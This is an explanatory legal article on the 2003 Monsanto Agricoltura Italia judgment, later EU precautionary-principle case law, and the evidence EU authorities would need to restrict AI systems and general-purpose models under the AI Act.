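# The Monsanto Agricoltura Italia judgment and the evidence needed for precautionary restrictions on AI in EU law

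## The Italian maize ban and what the Court decided

In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia SpA and Others v Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri* (2003), Case C-236/01, the European Court of Justice decided when a member state may suspend the sale of a new kind of food as a precaution. Italy had suspended the sale of foods made from genetically modified maize, several biotechnology companies had sued, and an Italian court asked what EU law required of the government. The Court held that a state may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning one based on scientifically unverified suppositions, but does not have to wait for full proof. The judgment is relevant to artificial intelligence because EU law now also allows restrictions on AI systems and models, often while experts still disagree about the danger. No known court decision applies the judgment to AI, so applying it there is an argument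 by analogy.

The precautionary principle in EU law allows authorities to take protective measures while the existence or extent of a risk is still uncertain. Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes it a basis of environmental policy without defining it, and the EU courts have extended it to human health. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), issued six months before the Italian ban, described the difficulty as balancing the freedom and rights of individuals, industry and organisations against the need to reduce the risk of harm.

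Many EU laws apply the precautionary principle through a safeguard clause, which lets a member state temporarily restrict a product that could otherwise circulate freely, subject to review at EU level. Safeguard clauses matter most in a harmonised field, where EU legislation sets common rules and national measures must meet the conditions in that legislation. Novel foods were such a field, so Italy could ban them only under those conditions.

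The dispute came to the Court of Justice as a request for a preliminary ruling. In this procedure, a national court asks about the meaning or validity of EU law, the Court of Justice answers, and the national court then decides the case. Much of the confusion about who won comes from this split between the two courts' roles.

### A notification in place of an assessment

Regulation 258/97 governed foods that people in the Community had not previously eaten to any significant degree. Under its normal procedure, a new food went through a safety assessment before sale. Under the simplified procedure in Article 5, the company only had to notify the Commission that it was putting the food on the market. Foods produced from genetically modified organisms but no longer containing them could use this procedure if they were "substantially equivalent" to existing foods in composition, nutritional value,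 metabolism, intended use and level of undesirable substances. A company could show equivalence with generally recognised scientific data or the opinion of a national food assessment body.

Monsanto and the other companies had such an opinion. According to the European Court of Justice, the UK's Advisory Committee on Novel Foods and Processes had concluded in September 1996, before the Regulation existed, that products derived from the maize in question were substantially equivalent to those from conventional maize. The companies attached the committee's opinions to three notifications, dated 10 December 1997, 30 January 1998 and 14 October 1998. The notifications covered foods such as flour from the maize lines Bt-11, MON 810 and MON 809, engineered to resist insects or tolerate a herbicide.

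The simplified procedure was already contentious. Dąbrowska, in *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market*, a commentary on the judgment in the *German Law Journal*, recounts that the Commission and the member states agreed to stop using it from January 1998 for genetically modified foods containing transgenic protein (protein produced by the inserted gene). The Commission still let these maize products through after that date because foods from similar lines had already entered the market in the same way. In a series of letters, Italy disputed both the products' equivalence to ordinary maize foods and the simplified procedure itself.

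### What Italy had in its file

The flour contained transgenic protein at levels between 0.04 and 30 parts per million. Italy's national health institute, the Istituto superiore di sanità, noted the residues in an opinion of 28 July 2000 but concluded that eating the foods "does not appear to present any danger to human and animal health". Other Italian scientific bodies had taken differing views, according to the European Court of Justice's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-236/01* (2003).

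On 4 August 2000, one week after the institute's opinion, the Italian prime minister signed a decree suspending trade in and use of the products. The decree cited Italy's failure to receive information it had requested and an EU review that was still pending. According to Perini (2005), in *Italy Biotechnology Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, it also rested on the claim that the maize was not substantially equivalent to conventional maize and had therefore missed the scrutiny it should have had. These are complaints about procedure and gaps in knowledge, and none identifies a way the flour might hurt someone.

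Politics may explain the decree's timing. The U.S. Embassy Rome's *Italy/Biotech* (2004), a leaked diplomatic cable, attributes the decree mainly to the Green Party's threat to leave Giuliano Amato's coalition government. The embassy was not neutral, since the United States was then challenging the ban at the World Trade Organization, but its account is consistent with the limited scientific evidence in the file.

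Italy based its ban on Article 12 of the Regulation, the safeguard clause. It allowed a member state to temporarily restrict or suspend a novel food if new information, or a reassessment of existing information, gave the state "detailed grounds" to consider that the food endangered human health or the environment. The state had to inform the Commission and the other member states immediately and give its reasons. The Commission then had to examine those reasons as soon as possible in the Standing Committee on Foodstuffs, where national representatives sat, and adopt appropriate measures. The state could keep its ban until those measures took effect. According to a briefing on the trade site SeedQuest, Italy was the only state to have invoked Article 12, and its decree also covered a fourth maize line, T25.

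On 7 September 2000 the EU's Scientific Committee on Food reported that the Italian material "does not provide specific scientific grounds" for thinking the foods dangerous. The Commission drafted a decision against the decree and put it before the Standing Committee. Dąbrowska recounts that several governments voiced their own doubts there about the simplified procedure, and that the Commission never called a vote. This reflected an informal moratorium on authorising genetically modified organisms, in place since 1998. The Regulation provided a way to resolve such a deadlock. If the Committee gave no favourable opinion, the proposal went to the Council of ministers, and if the Council had not acted after three months, the Commission was to adopt the measures itself. The Commission did not use this procedure, so the decree stayed in force even though the EU's own scientists had found it unsupported.

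The companies and their trade association, Assobiotec, sued in the regional administrative court of Lazio in November 2000. That court referred four questions to the Court of Justice on 18 April 2001.

### Equivalence is a comparison

The Lazio court first asked whether flour containing transgenic protein could count as substantially equivalent at all. The European Court of Justice held that residues at certain levels do not rule out equivalence unless the scientific knowledge available at the initial assessment allows experts to identify a risk of dangerous effects on health. The Court treated substantial equivalence as a method of comparing a new food with its conventional counterpart to find out whether it needs a full safety assessment. A food that fails the comparison must go through that assessment, but is not necessarily unsafe. The Lazio court had to decide whether the Italian flour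 passed.

The Court largely followed its Advocate General, Siegbert Alber. (The legal database vLex wrongly credits the opinion to Philippe Léger.) The European Court of Justice's press release *Opinion of Advocate General Alber in Case C-236/01* (2003) reports that he too would have allowed traces of transgenic protein, provided the foods were absolutely safe for health. Alber also observed that none of the parties, not even the Italian government, had claimed that the foods presented a risk to human health.

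The Court then rejected some procedural objections to the use of Article 12. It held that the Commission's silence after a notification was not tacit consent, so Italy had no consent to challenge before acting. Member States could also use the safeguard clause whichever procedure a food had gone through, and whether or not the company had used that procedure correctly. The Court still had to decide how good the evidence had to be.

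### The evidence test in paragraphs 105 to 114

The Court starts from the Regulation's two aims, a working internal market in novel foods and the protection of public health. The internal market would not work if a state could suspend any food on a hunch. In paragraph 106, the Court therefore rules out protective measures based on a "purely hypothetical approach to risk" and on "mere suppositions" that science has not yet verified.

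Under paragraph 107, the state must also base its measure on a risk assessment that is "as complete as possible in the particular circumstances of an individual case". A risk assessment is a scientific examination of a hazard, its likelihood and its severity. It must indicate that the measure is necessary to stop the food from endangering consumers. Dąbrowska takes the word "necessary" as a sign that the principle of proportionality applies to such national bans.

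Paragraphs 108 and 109 place the burden of proof on the state. Article 12 demands detailed grounds, so the state's reasons "cannot be of a general nature", and an objection to genetically modified food as such would fail. But the state only needs evidence that indicates a specific risk from the foods in question, not proof that the risk is real. The European Court of Justice accepted this lighter burden because foods received only a limited safety analysis under the simplified procedure and because safeguard measures are essentially temporary. The first reason would not help a government that wanted to suspend a product that had been thoroughly assessed before sale, and the second would not support a permanent ban.

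In paragraphs 110 and 111, the Court said that the safeguard clause gives specific expression to the precautionary principle, so courts must read the clause's conditions in light of that principle. Where the existence or extent of a risk to health is uncertain, a state may protect people before "the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent". The Court was restating established law. The authorities it cited in this part of the judgment included *Pfizer*, *Alpharma*, *EFTA Surveillance Authority v Norway* and the cases on the British beef ban during the BSE crisis.

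Under paragraph 112, a state may therefore act even if inadequate scientific data prevent it from carrying out as full a risk assessment as possible.

Paragraphs 107 and 112 are consistent because they deal with different reasons why an assessment may be incomplete. Paragraph 107 requires the authority to collect and examine all the existing evidence so far as the circumstances allow, while paragraph 112 covers evidence that nobody has. The drafting makes them look contradictory, since an assessment "as full as possible" can never, taken literally, be impossible. A government need not wait for a long-term feeding study that no laboratory has run. But if the study is in a public archive and the ministry has not opened it, the ministry has failed under paragraph 107 and cannot plead scientific uncertainty. Nor does paragraph 112 allow a state to skip the assessment altogether, because paragraph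 113 presupposes that the national authorities have one.

In the next paragraph, 113, the Court sets the minimum evidence required. However incomplete the assessment, it must supply specific evidence, meaning indications of a particular risk from a particular product. The evidence may leave some scientific uncertainty, but it must allow the authority "reasonably to conclude" that the measure is needed to keep foods with potential health risks off the market. The authority must base this conclusion on the most reliable science available and the latest international research. Paragraph 114 gives the formal answer to the Lazio court.

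The Court did not specify which experts or institutions produce science that counts, an omission Dąbrowska finds astonishing in a judgment that relies so heavily on science. It also paid little attention to whether a state's information was new, although Article 12 refers to new information or a reassessment of existing information.

The Court did not apply the test to Italy's file either. Little in that file points to a specific risk, as paragraph 113 requires. The national institute had seen no apparent danger, and the EU committee had found no specific grounds. Italy was still waiting for information, but this showed only a gap in its knowledge. Paragraph 112 excuses such a gap only when there is evidence of a specific risk.

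### Why the simplified procedure survived

The Lazio court had also asked whether the simplified procedure, which did not require a full risk assessment, was lawful under the precautionary principle. The European Court of Justice found nothing that affected its validity. Companies could not use the procedure where dangers were identifiable, because a fuller assessment was then obligatory. After a product went on sale, the EU institutions could re-examine a finding of equivalence, and member states could invoke the safeguard clause. Light scrutiny before sale was acceptable partly because states could intervene later, so the Court could not make that power too hard to use. The legislature nevertheless abolished the simplified procedure for genetically modified foods in the same month, through Regulation 1829/2003.

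### Two winners, and an annulment in Rome

The Court interpreted the Regulation and sent the case back, without upholding or annulling the Italian decree. Some press reports on the day of the judgment described the outcome differently. Reuters reported a ruling in Italy's favour, and another report said the Court had declared that Italy was entitled to its ban. The campaign group GMWatch collected both in *Court allows GM ban by Italy and other countries* (2003).

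Both sides welcomed parts of the judgment. Brans (2003), in *European Court Ruling on GMO Ban*, another report for the US Department of Agriculture, collected the reactions. Greenpeace welcomed the reminder that member states have rights. The industry association EuropaBio welcomed the requirement of sound scientific evidence rather than supposition or short-term political aims. Monsanto said it was confident of final victory and pointed to the Italian institute's own opinion. The judgment put beyond doubt that member states could suspend a food on uncertain evidence, but also that they needed specific evidence, which Italy did not appear to have. Dąbrowska, writing before the case had finished in Italy, thought that both sides had won in principle but that the practical result went against the Italian government.

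The Lazio court agreed and annulled the decree on 29 November 2004. Perini reports that it quoted several scientific opinions in favour of the maize products and accepted that they could be considered substantially equivalent to conventional ones. The U.S. Embassy Rome also quotes the judges' remark that, after years of sale on both sides of the Atlantic, nobody had reported any "serious and irreversible threats" to health from the products. Used as a legal test, this remark would be stricter than anything in the Luxembourg judgment, which does not make a state wait for reports of harm. The embassy's summary of the law, that a state needs "detailed, proven grounds", also overstates what a state must show. Read alongside the favourable scientific opinions, though, the remark only confirmed that Italy had nothing specific to counter them.

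Either side could have appealed, but the embassy's contacts thought an appeal was unlikely. By then the temporary suspension had lasted more than four years. American exports of corn gluten feed to Italy, close to 200,000 tons a year before the decree, had fallen to almost nothing.

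## How much evidence later cases have required

The Monsanto Agricoltura Italia judgment did not set a single standard of proof for precautionary measures in EU law. Courts still reject measures based on a purely hypothetical risk, but how much more evidence they require depends on who adopts the measure, what the legislation says and how closely the court reviews the decision.

### What EU institutions have to show

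Much of the Court's language in 2003 came from two judgments that the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) had given a year earlier. In December 1998 the Council had withdrawn permission to use four antibiotics as growth promoters in animal feed. The antibiotics also had uses in human medicine, and the Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to people. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) recounts that scientists could not establish that this would happen or how serious it would be. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, and Alpharma, the largest supplier of bacitracin zinc in the European Economic Area, each sued and lost.

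In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance required a risk to be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available" when the authority acts, but not conclusively proven. The court excluded hypothetical risks because nobody can prove that an antibiotic in feed carries no present or future risk, so an authority free to act on conjecture could ban any additive.

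The judges then split risk assessment into a scientific task and a political one. Experts identify the hazard, estimate exposure and describe the resulting risk. The institutions decide how much risk is too much for society, then compare the experts' findings with that limit. In setting it, they may consider how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and whether it might appear only after a delay. An institution can therefore act on a fairly low probability if the harm would be grave and permanent, but it cannot substitute a political choice for a scientific assessment.

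Pfizer's case (T-13/99) tested this division, because the EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition had found that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it. The Council banned it anyway. Segnana reports that the Court allowed this because the committee only gave advice, but required an institution that rejects such advice to give reasons of at least the same scientific level. The Council could cite three studies linking virginiamycin to resistance in humans. In Alpharma's case, the committee had given no opinion on bacitracin zinc. The Court said that institutions could act without one only in exceptional circumstances, but it accepted the committee's opinions on the other antibiotics, together with reports from international and national bodies, in its place.

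Italy also acted against scientific advice in 2000. Unlike Italy, the Council could name a way the product might cause harm, cite research on it and explain why it disagreed with its advisers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach to pesticides in *Bayer CropScience* (Case C-499/18 P), decided in May 2021. In 2013 the Commission had restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides to protect bees. The Court found nothing in the pesticides regulation (1107/2009) to support Bayer's argument that a product already approved after a full assessment should be harder to restrict than a new one. The Commission needed "solid and convincing evidence" raising reasonable doubt about whether the substance still met the approval criteria, and the company then had to show that the substance met them. The Commission could act without an exhaustive risk assessment and without waiting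 for studies already under way.

Part of the dispute was about how far the Commission could go beyond what had been tested. Everyone accepted that deaths of individual bees were correlated with harm to colonies, but nobody knew how many bees a colony could lose before it was in danger. The Court held that the Commission could act without knowing that number. The Commission had also banned leaf sprays, although the European Food Safety Authority had assessed only treated seeds and granules. The General Court allowed this only so far as the Commission could reasonably assume that sprays posed similar risks. It accepted the argument that spray falls on the soil and roots carry the chemical up into the plant, but rejected an argument about the chemical moving down from the leaves because both sides' studies were too weak. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not consider that reasoning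 purely hypothetical.

The Commission may review a substance's approval at any time, even without new science, but it may restrict the substance only if it has new scientific or technical knowledge that undermines the earlier approval. Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021) quotes a Bayer spokesperson complaining that the Commission now had "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence. That is a fair description of the power to open a review, but not of the power to restrict a substance.

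### States acting without common EU rules

Member states usually have less discretion. Where no EU legislation sets common rules, a state that blocks a product lawfully sold elsewhere must justify the trade barrier on health grounds. It may choose its own level of protection, but the courts have examined the evidence closely.

In 2001 the EFTA Court, which applies single market rules to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, decided *EFTA Surveillance Authority v Norway* (Case E-3/00). Norway had refused to allow cornflakes fortified with vitamins and iron, largely because its population did not need the extra nutrients. The court accepted that a state may act before the science is certain, but the state must still identify the possible harm to health and evaluate the risk comprehensively, using the most recent science. Norway had not done so, and its population's lack of need for the nutrients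 was not evidence that they were harmful.

The Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Commission v Denmark* (Case C-192/01), two weeks after the Italian judgment. Denmark refused foods enriched with vitamins or minerals unless they met a nutritional need. The Court accepted that a state may restrict a food when studies are inconclusive but real harm remains likely if the risk materialises, a formula that reappears in *Bayer CropScience*. Denmark lost because it had applied its policy to all enriched foods without assessing the risk from particular vitamins and minerals.

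### When the clause demands a clear and serious risk

Legislation can also set the threshold higher than it was in 2003. The safeguard clause Italy relied on required only "detailed grounds". Article 34 of Regulation 1829/2003, on genetically modified food and feed, allows emergency measures against an authorised product only where it is "evident" that the product is likely to pose a "serious risk" to people, animals or the environment. The two main cases on Article 34 both concerned MON 810, one of the maize lines in the Italian dispute, but in these cases the governments wanted to stop farmers growing it.

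France suspended the planting of MON 810 maize in 2007 and 2008. On 12 February 2008 it told the Commission that it was taking an emergency measure under Article 34 of Regulation 1829/2003. Eight days later it instead cited Article 23 of Directive 2001/18, a safeguard clause that, like Italy's, requires only "detailed grounds". The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union which clause applied and how much evidence each required. In *Monsanto and Others* (2011), usually known as *Monsanto SAS*, the Court held that France could use only Article 34, because Monsanto had notified the maize as an existing product under the regulation.

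The Court of Justice of the European Union read Article 34 as requiring urgency and "a significant risk which clearly jeopardises" health or the environment, established by new evidence based on reliable scientific data. For the rest of the test, it repeated the rules in paragraphs 106 and 107 of the 2003 judgment, which reject restrictions based on hypothetical risk and require the most complete risk assessment possible. It left out paragraphs 112 and 113, which are more permissive about inadequate data. It used the precautionary principle only to interpret the procedure, under which a state must inform the Commission no later than when it adopts the measure. The Conseil d'État annulled the French ban in November 2011.

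The Court of Justice of the European Union did not settle until *Fidenato and Others* (2017) whether a state that could not meet the conditions of Article 34 could rely on the precautionary principle instead. In April 2013 Italy asked the Commission to prohibit the cultivation of MON 810 maize and sent studies by two national research institutes. The Commission saw no urgent need to do so but asked the European Food Safety Authority to examine the studies. Italy imposed its own ban in July, before the Authority had reported. In September the Authority found no new science-based evidence in the Italian documents to justify the ban. Prosecutors meanwhile charged Giorgio Fidenato and two others with growing the maize, and the criminal court in Udine asked whether the precautionary principle could support the ban even if the risk was neither evident nor serious.

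The Court held that a state that has not shown an evident and serious risk, as Article 34 requires for emergency measures, cannot rely on the general precautionary clause in EU food law instead. That clause, Article 7 of Regulation 178/2002, allows provisional measures once an assessment has identified "the possibility of harmful effects on health" and scientific uncertainty persists. In Article 34, the legislature laid down a precise rule, which authorities must read in the light of the precautionary principle but may not use the principle to relax. If states could rely on Article 7 whenever they failed to meet Article 34's stricter condition, that condition would have no effect.

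Following Advocate General Bobek's opinion (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union attributed the difference to the products each article covers. Article 34 covers products authorised under the Regulation, whereas Article 7 covers all food, including products that have never gone through an authorisation procedure. This fits the 2003 judgment, which lightened Italy's burden of proof because the products had undergone only limited analysis before sale.

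Prior authorisation cannot be the whole explanation, though. The wording of each clause matters more than any general rule about approved products. Article 23 of Directive 2001/18 also applies to products with full written consent, yet it requires only "detailed grounds". In *Bayer CropScience*, the insecticides had also been approved, and the Commission faced no higher burden.

Article 34 also reflects a decision about who should control the risk. In both maize cases the Court stressed that assessing and managing a serious and evident risk is ultimately the responsibility of the Commission and the Council, so that states do not treat the same risk differently. GAVC Law's *Now you see me, now you don't* (2017) explains *Fidenato* by pre-emption. Once EU legislation has settled how to manage a risk, states can act only in the ways it allows. Corcione (2018) also sees the judgment as confirming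 the EU's wish to keep full control over the scientific risks of genetically modified organisms, but notes that recent legislation had given states much more freedom over them.

In *Fidenato*, however, the Court also held that a state may keep and even renew an interim ban until the EU adopts a decision on it. The Commission had told the committee of national representatives about Italy's ban but had never given the committee a draft decision to vote on. National courts can examine such a ban in the meantime, as the Udine court was doing.

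### How closely the courts look

When EU institutions make complex scientific judgments, the courts check only for a manifest error, a misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion, and do not decide which scientists are right. In *Alpharma* the Court of First Instance partly extended this restraint to the institutions' findings of fact.

It also held that procedure matters more when the institutions have this much freedom. They must examine "carefully and impartially all the relevant aspects" of the case, and a thorough assessment by independent experts is one of the safeguards against arbitrary decisions. Even if a company cannot persuade a court to re-weigh the science, it can still show that the authority left part of it out.

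In 2022, the General Court annulled the Commission's classification of certain powder forms of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled. France and the Commission appealed (Cases C-71/23 P and C-82/23 P), and the Court of Justice dismissed both appeals in August 2025. The EU's scientific committee had relied on a study of rats without taking into account everything relevant to how far the particles had overloaded the animals' lungs. The case was about classifying a hazard, not a precautionary ban, but the duty to consider all the relevant evidence is the same.

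Challenges to legislation are harder to win. In *Blaise and Others* (Case C-616/17), decided in 2019, French activists faced prosecution for damaging containers of glyphosate weedkiller. *Fact or Fiction* (Paulini 2020) describes how they pleaded necessity and the precautionary principle. They argued that the EU's pesticide Regulation was too weak to satisfy the principle. The Court of Justice accepted that the principle binds the legislature, but it looked only for a manifest error and upheld the Regulation.

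Courts have shown the same restraint when manufacturers challenge restrictions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Products made from oxo-degradable plastic* (2024) reports that in *Symphony* (Case T-745/20) the General Court found no manifest error in the EU's 2019 ban on these plastics. The General Court cited paragraph 106 of the European Court of Justice's 2003 judgment by analogy when discussing decisions aimed at "zero risk". The 2003 rule therefore applies beyond food and national bans, although it did not help Symphony.

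A measure must also be proportionate. If several measures would work, the authority must choose the least restrictive, and the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. In practice this is a mild test for EU institutions, because the courts usually ask only whether the measure was manifestly inappropriate. Bayer objected that the Commission's study of costs and benefits amounted to four bullet points. The General Court had replied that the Commission needed only to acquaint itself with the likely effects of acting and of not acting, and the appeal did not change that. The General Court reasoned that precise figures would usually be impossible, since an authority that knew all the consequences would not need the precautionary principle.

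Precautionary measures are supposed to be open to revision. Article 7 of Regulation 178/2002 requires a review within a reasonable time, which depends on the nature of the risk and the information needed to clarify it. The review's effectiveness depends on the body responsible for it. Under *Fidenato*, a national ban can continue for as long as the Commission fails to bring about an EU decision. Italy's first maize ban similarly lasted four years.

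### Is the case law consistent?

Ferri (2025) surveys the case law in *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies* and finds that the nature, definition, scope, application and justiciability of the precautionary principle all remain uncertain. This is understandable, since the Commission could restrict an approved insecticide on reasonable doubt, while Italy could not stop farmers planting an approved maize without an evident and serious risk. Some also complain that the principle has little effect of its own. If courts defer to the institutions both when they restrict a product, as in *Symphony*, and when they decline to, as in *Blaise*, the result seems to depend on who made the decision.

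Differences in the legislation explain much of the apparent inconsistency. Regulation 1107/2009 and Article 34 set different conditions, and the Court applied each as written. Segnana defends deference on democratic grounds, arguing that when science cannot settle whether a risk is real, political bodies rather than scientists should decide whether society should accept it. The authorities do not always win. Norway and Denmark lost because they lacked a proper assessment, and the Commission lost over titanium dioxide because the assessment was incomplete.

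This answers the charge that the case law is inconsistent better than the complaint that it is unpredictable. The Court relied on prior authorisation in *Fidenato* but gave it no weight in *Bayer CropScience*, and phrases such as "solid and convincing" leave judges considerable discretion. A government or company can usually tell from the legislation which test applies, but not always whether its evidence will meet that test.

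| Case | Who acted | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EFTA Surveillance Authority v Norway* (2001) | State, no common rules | Identified harm and comprehensive evaluation of the risk | Norway lost |
| *Pfizer* and *Alpharma* (2002) | Council | Risk "adequately backed up" by available data | Bans upheld |
| *Commission v Denmark* (2003) | State, no common rules | Detailed assessment; real harm still likely if the risk materialises | Denmark lost |
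| *Monsanto SAS* (2011) | State, harmonised field | "Clear and serious risk", plus urgency | French court annulled the ban |
| *Fidenato* (2017) | State, harmonised field | "Evident" and "serious" risk | Precaution alone could not justify the ban |
| *Blaise* (2019) | EU legislature | Manifest error | Pesticide rules upheld |
| *Bayer CropScience* (2021) | Commission | "Solid and convincing evidence" raising reasonable doubt | Restrictions upheld |
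| *Symphony* (2024) | EU legislature | Manifest error | Ban upheld by the General Court |
| Titanium dioxide appeals (2025) | Commission | All relevant factors considered | Classification stayed annulled |

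## Which EU powers can restrict an AI system or model

The AI Act has no exact equivalent of the safeguard clause that Italy used in 2000. Italy needed detailed grounds for thinking a food was dangerous, whereas most powers in the Act require an authority to find, or at least suspect, a breach of the rules. The difference matters because the Court confirmed in *Fidenato* that an authority cannot use the precautionary principle to avoid a condition in the legislation.

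The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) distinguishes AI systems, the products and services people use, from general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which developers build into many systems. National authorities supervise most systems, and the Commission supervises models through its AI Office. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the Act in July 2026 and also gave the AI Office sole charge of many well-known systems.

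### National powers over AI systems

Market surveillance authorities in each member state check products on sale. The procedure in Article 79 of the AI Act begins when an authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act takes its definition of a product presenting a risk from Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general market surveillance law. That definition covers products that could do more harm than is reasonable and acceptable in normal or foreseeable use, so an authority can investigate a system before an accident happens.

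Sufficient reason justifies only an evaluation of whether the system complies with the Act, though. If it does not, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority must take provisional measures, which can include banning the system from the national market. It must then tell the Commission and the other member states about the alleged breach, the risk involved and the company's defence.

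To ban a system under Article 79, therefore, an authority needs evidence of both a breach and a risk. One example is a prohibition in force since 2 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council explain that a provider may not market a system if non-consensual intimate images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has no adequate safeguards. To find a breach, an authority could test the system repeatedly and examine the safeguards. It would not have to estimate the harm to victims, because the legislature has already decided that the practice is unacceptable.

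The Act places few duties on many other systems, and its preamble is unclear about whether authorities can restrict them. One recital, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, a law firm's edition of the enforcement rules, allows measures against all AI systems that present a risk. Another, reproduced on the legal text site Springlex, applies the safeguard procedure only to high-risk systems, prohibited systems and systems that break the transparency rules. A chatbot outside those groups might endanger users without breaching the Act. An authority could then rely directly on Regulation 2019/1020, which also applies to AI systems. It allows action against a product that is likely to endanger its users' health or safety, even if the product meets every specific rule. When an authority treats a risk as serious under that Regulation, it must base its decision on an assessment of the hazard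 and its likelihood, much as paragraph 107 of the 2003 judgment requires.

The rules on high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select staff, do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules will mostly not cover systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, but for now authorities can use it to enforce little beyond the prohibitions and the transparency duties.

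Article 81 sets a firmer timetable for EU review than the food Regulation did. Other national authorities and the Commission have three months to object to a provisional measure, and if nobody does, the measure counts as justified. If there is an objection, the Commission must decide within six months of the original notification. For prohibited practices, the periods are 30 days to object and 60 days to decide. If the Commission approves the measure, every member state must restrict the system. If it rejects the measure, the state that imposed it must lift it. The Act has no rule for a missed Commission deadline, but by analogy with *Fidenato*, the national measure would probably stay in force.

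### A system that complies but is still dangerous

Article 82 is the closest parallel to the clause Italy used. It applies when an authority evaluates a high-risk system and finds that it complies with the Act but "nevertheless presents a risk" to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must first consult the national body responsible for fundamental rights, then require the company to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk. The company must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU.

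The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, in the text reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An authority can therefore "find" a risk without proving that harm will occur, but it must have some basis for judging both probability and severity, which a purely hypothetical risk would not provide. This definition narrows the gap between finding a risk, which might seem to require more certainty, and having the "detailed grounds" that Italy needed.

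The Court lightened Italy's burden of proof because analysis before sale was limited and the measure was temporary. These reasons apply only partly to AI systems. Providers will assess most of the high-risk systems in Annex III without an outside body, so a government could argue that those systems have also had only limited scrutiny. But Article 82 does not require measures to be temporary. The Commission must examine them "without undue delay" and decide whether they are justified, but it has no fixed deadline.

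Article 82 also has little practical use until December 2027. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, along with the duties for those systems, so there are arguably no high-risk systems to which the article could apply before then.

### Systems under the AI Office

Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone enforces the AI Act against providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model. It is also the sole enforcer for AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT would ordinarily fall under the first rule because OpenAI builds it on its own models. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, certain critical infrastructure systems, and systems that police or border authorities provide.

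A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these providers cannot use Article 79 itself. It can send the AI Office a reasoned request describing the facts, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The AI Office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach before it opens a formal investigation, and it must establish a breach before it adopts a non-compliance decision. The AI Office also has the powers of a national market surveillance authority, including those over systems that present a risk. It must notify the national authority concerned before banning or withdrawing a system, but it does not need that authority's consent.

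The Article 81 review fits these cases badly because "AI Office" in the Act legally means the Commission, so the Commission would be reviewing its own measure. The Court of Justice provides the independent check and can also change the amount of any fine.

### How the Commission can act against a model

The Commission's powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). They are widest for models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as risk that is specific to the most capable models and could have significant effects across the EU.

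Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can start the procedure by sending the AI Office a qualified alert if the panel has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The words "concrete" and "identifiable" resemble the Court's demand for specific evidence, and a general warning about advanced AI would not meet them. Suspicion is a low threshold, but an alert only allows the Commission to look into the matter, which it can also do without one.

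The Commission may first request documents and information under Article 91. The AI Office may then evaluate the model itself under Article 92, either to judge compliance when the documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks. In July 2026 the Commission set out how these evaluations work in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It may demand any level of access that the provider's own employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and may require the provider to switch off logging that could reveal what the evaluators are testing. Because the Commission has a duty to examine the available evidence, it would struggle to rely on scientific uncertainty about something it could have tested with these powers but did not.

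Article 93 then allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request three kinds of measure:

- compliance with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation and copyright
- mitigation of a risk, where an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk"
- restriction of the model's supply, its withdrawal or its recall

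### Does a ban need the same evidence as mitigation?

The words "serious and substantiated concern" appear only in the point about mitigation. Read literally, the provision would let the Commission ask a provider to withdraw a model whenever withdrawal was necessary and appropriate, even without an evaluation and even if the model posed no systemic risk. The legislature could have attached the same condition to withdrawal but did not. The omission also makes practical sense, because the Commission may need to take a model off the market when its provider persistently breaks the rules, whether or not the model is dangerous.

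The literal reading is odd when applied to a dangerous model, however, because the Commission would need an evaluation and a substantiated concern to request an extra safeguard, but neither to request withdrawal, which burdens the provider far more. A court applying the proportionality test would ask why mitigation was not enough, and the Commission probably could not answer without the kind of evidence it needs to request mitigation.

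The condition probably does not formally govern withdrawal, but a withdrawal based on systemic risk probably needs evidence at least as strong as the condition requires. No court has decided the point. *Fidenato* does not settle it, because the state in that case wanted to relax an express condition, whereas a provider here would be asking the court to add one.

Article 93 only allows the Commission to request measures, so the Commission cannot use it to take a model off the market if the provider refuses. Under Article 101, however, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard.

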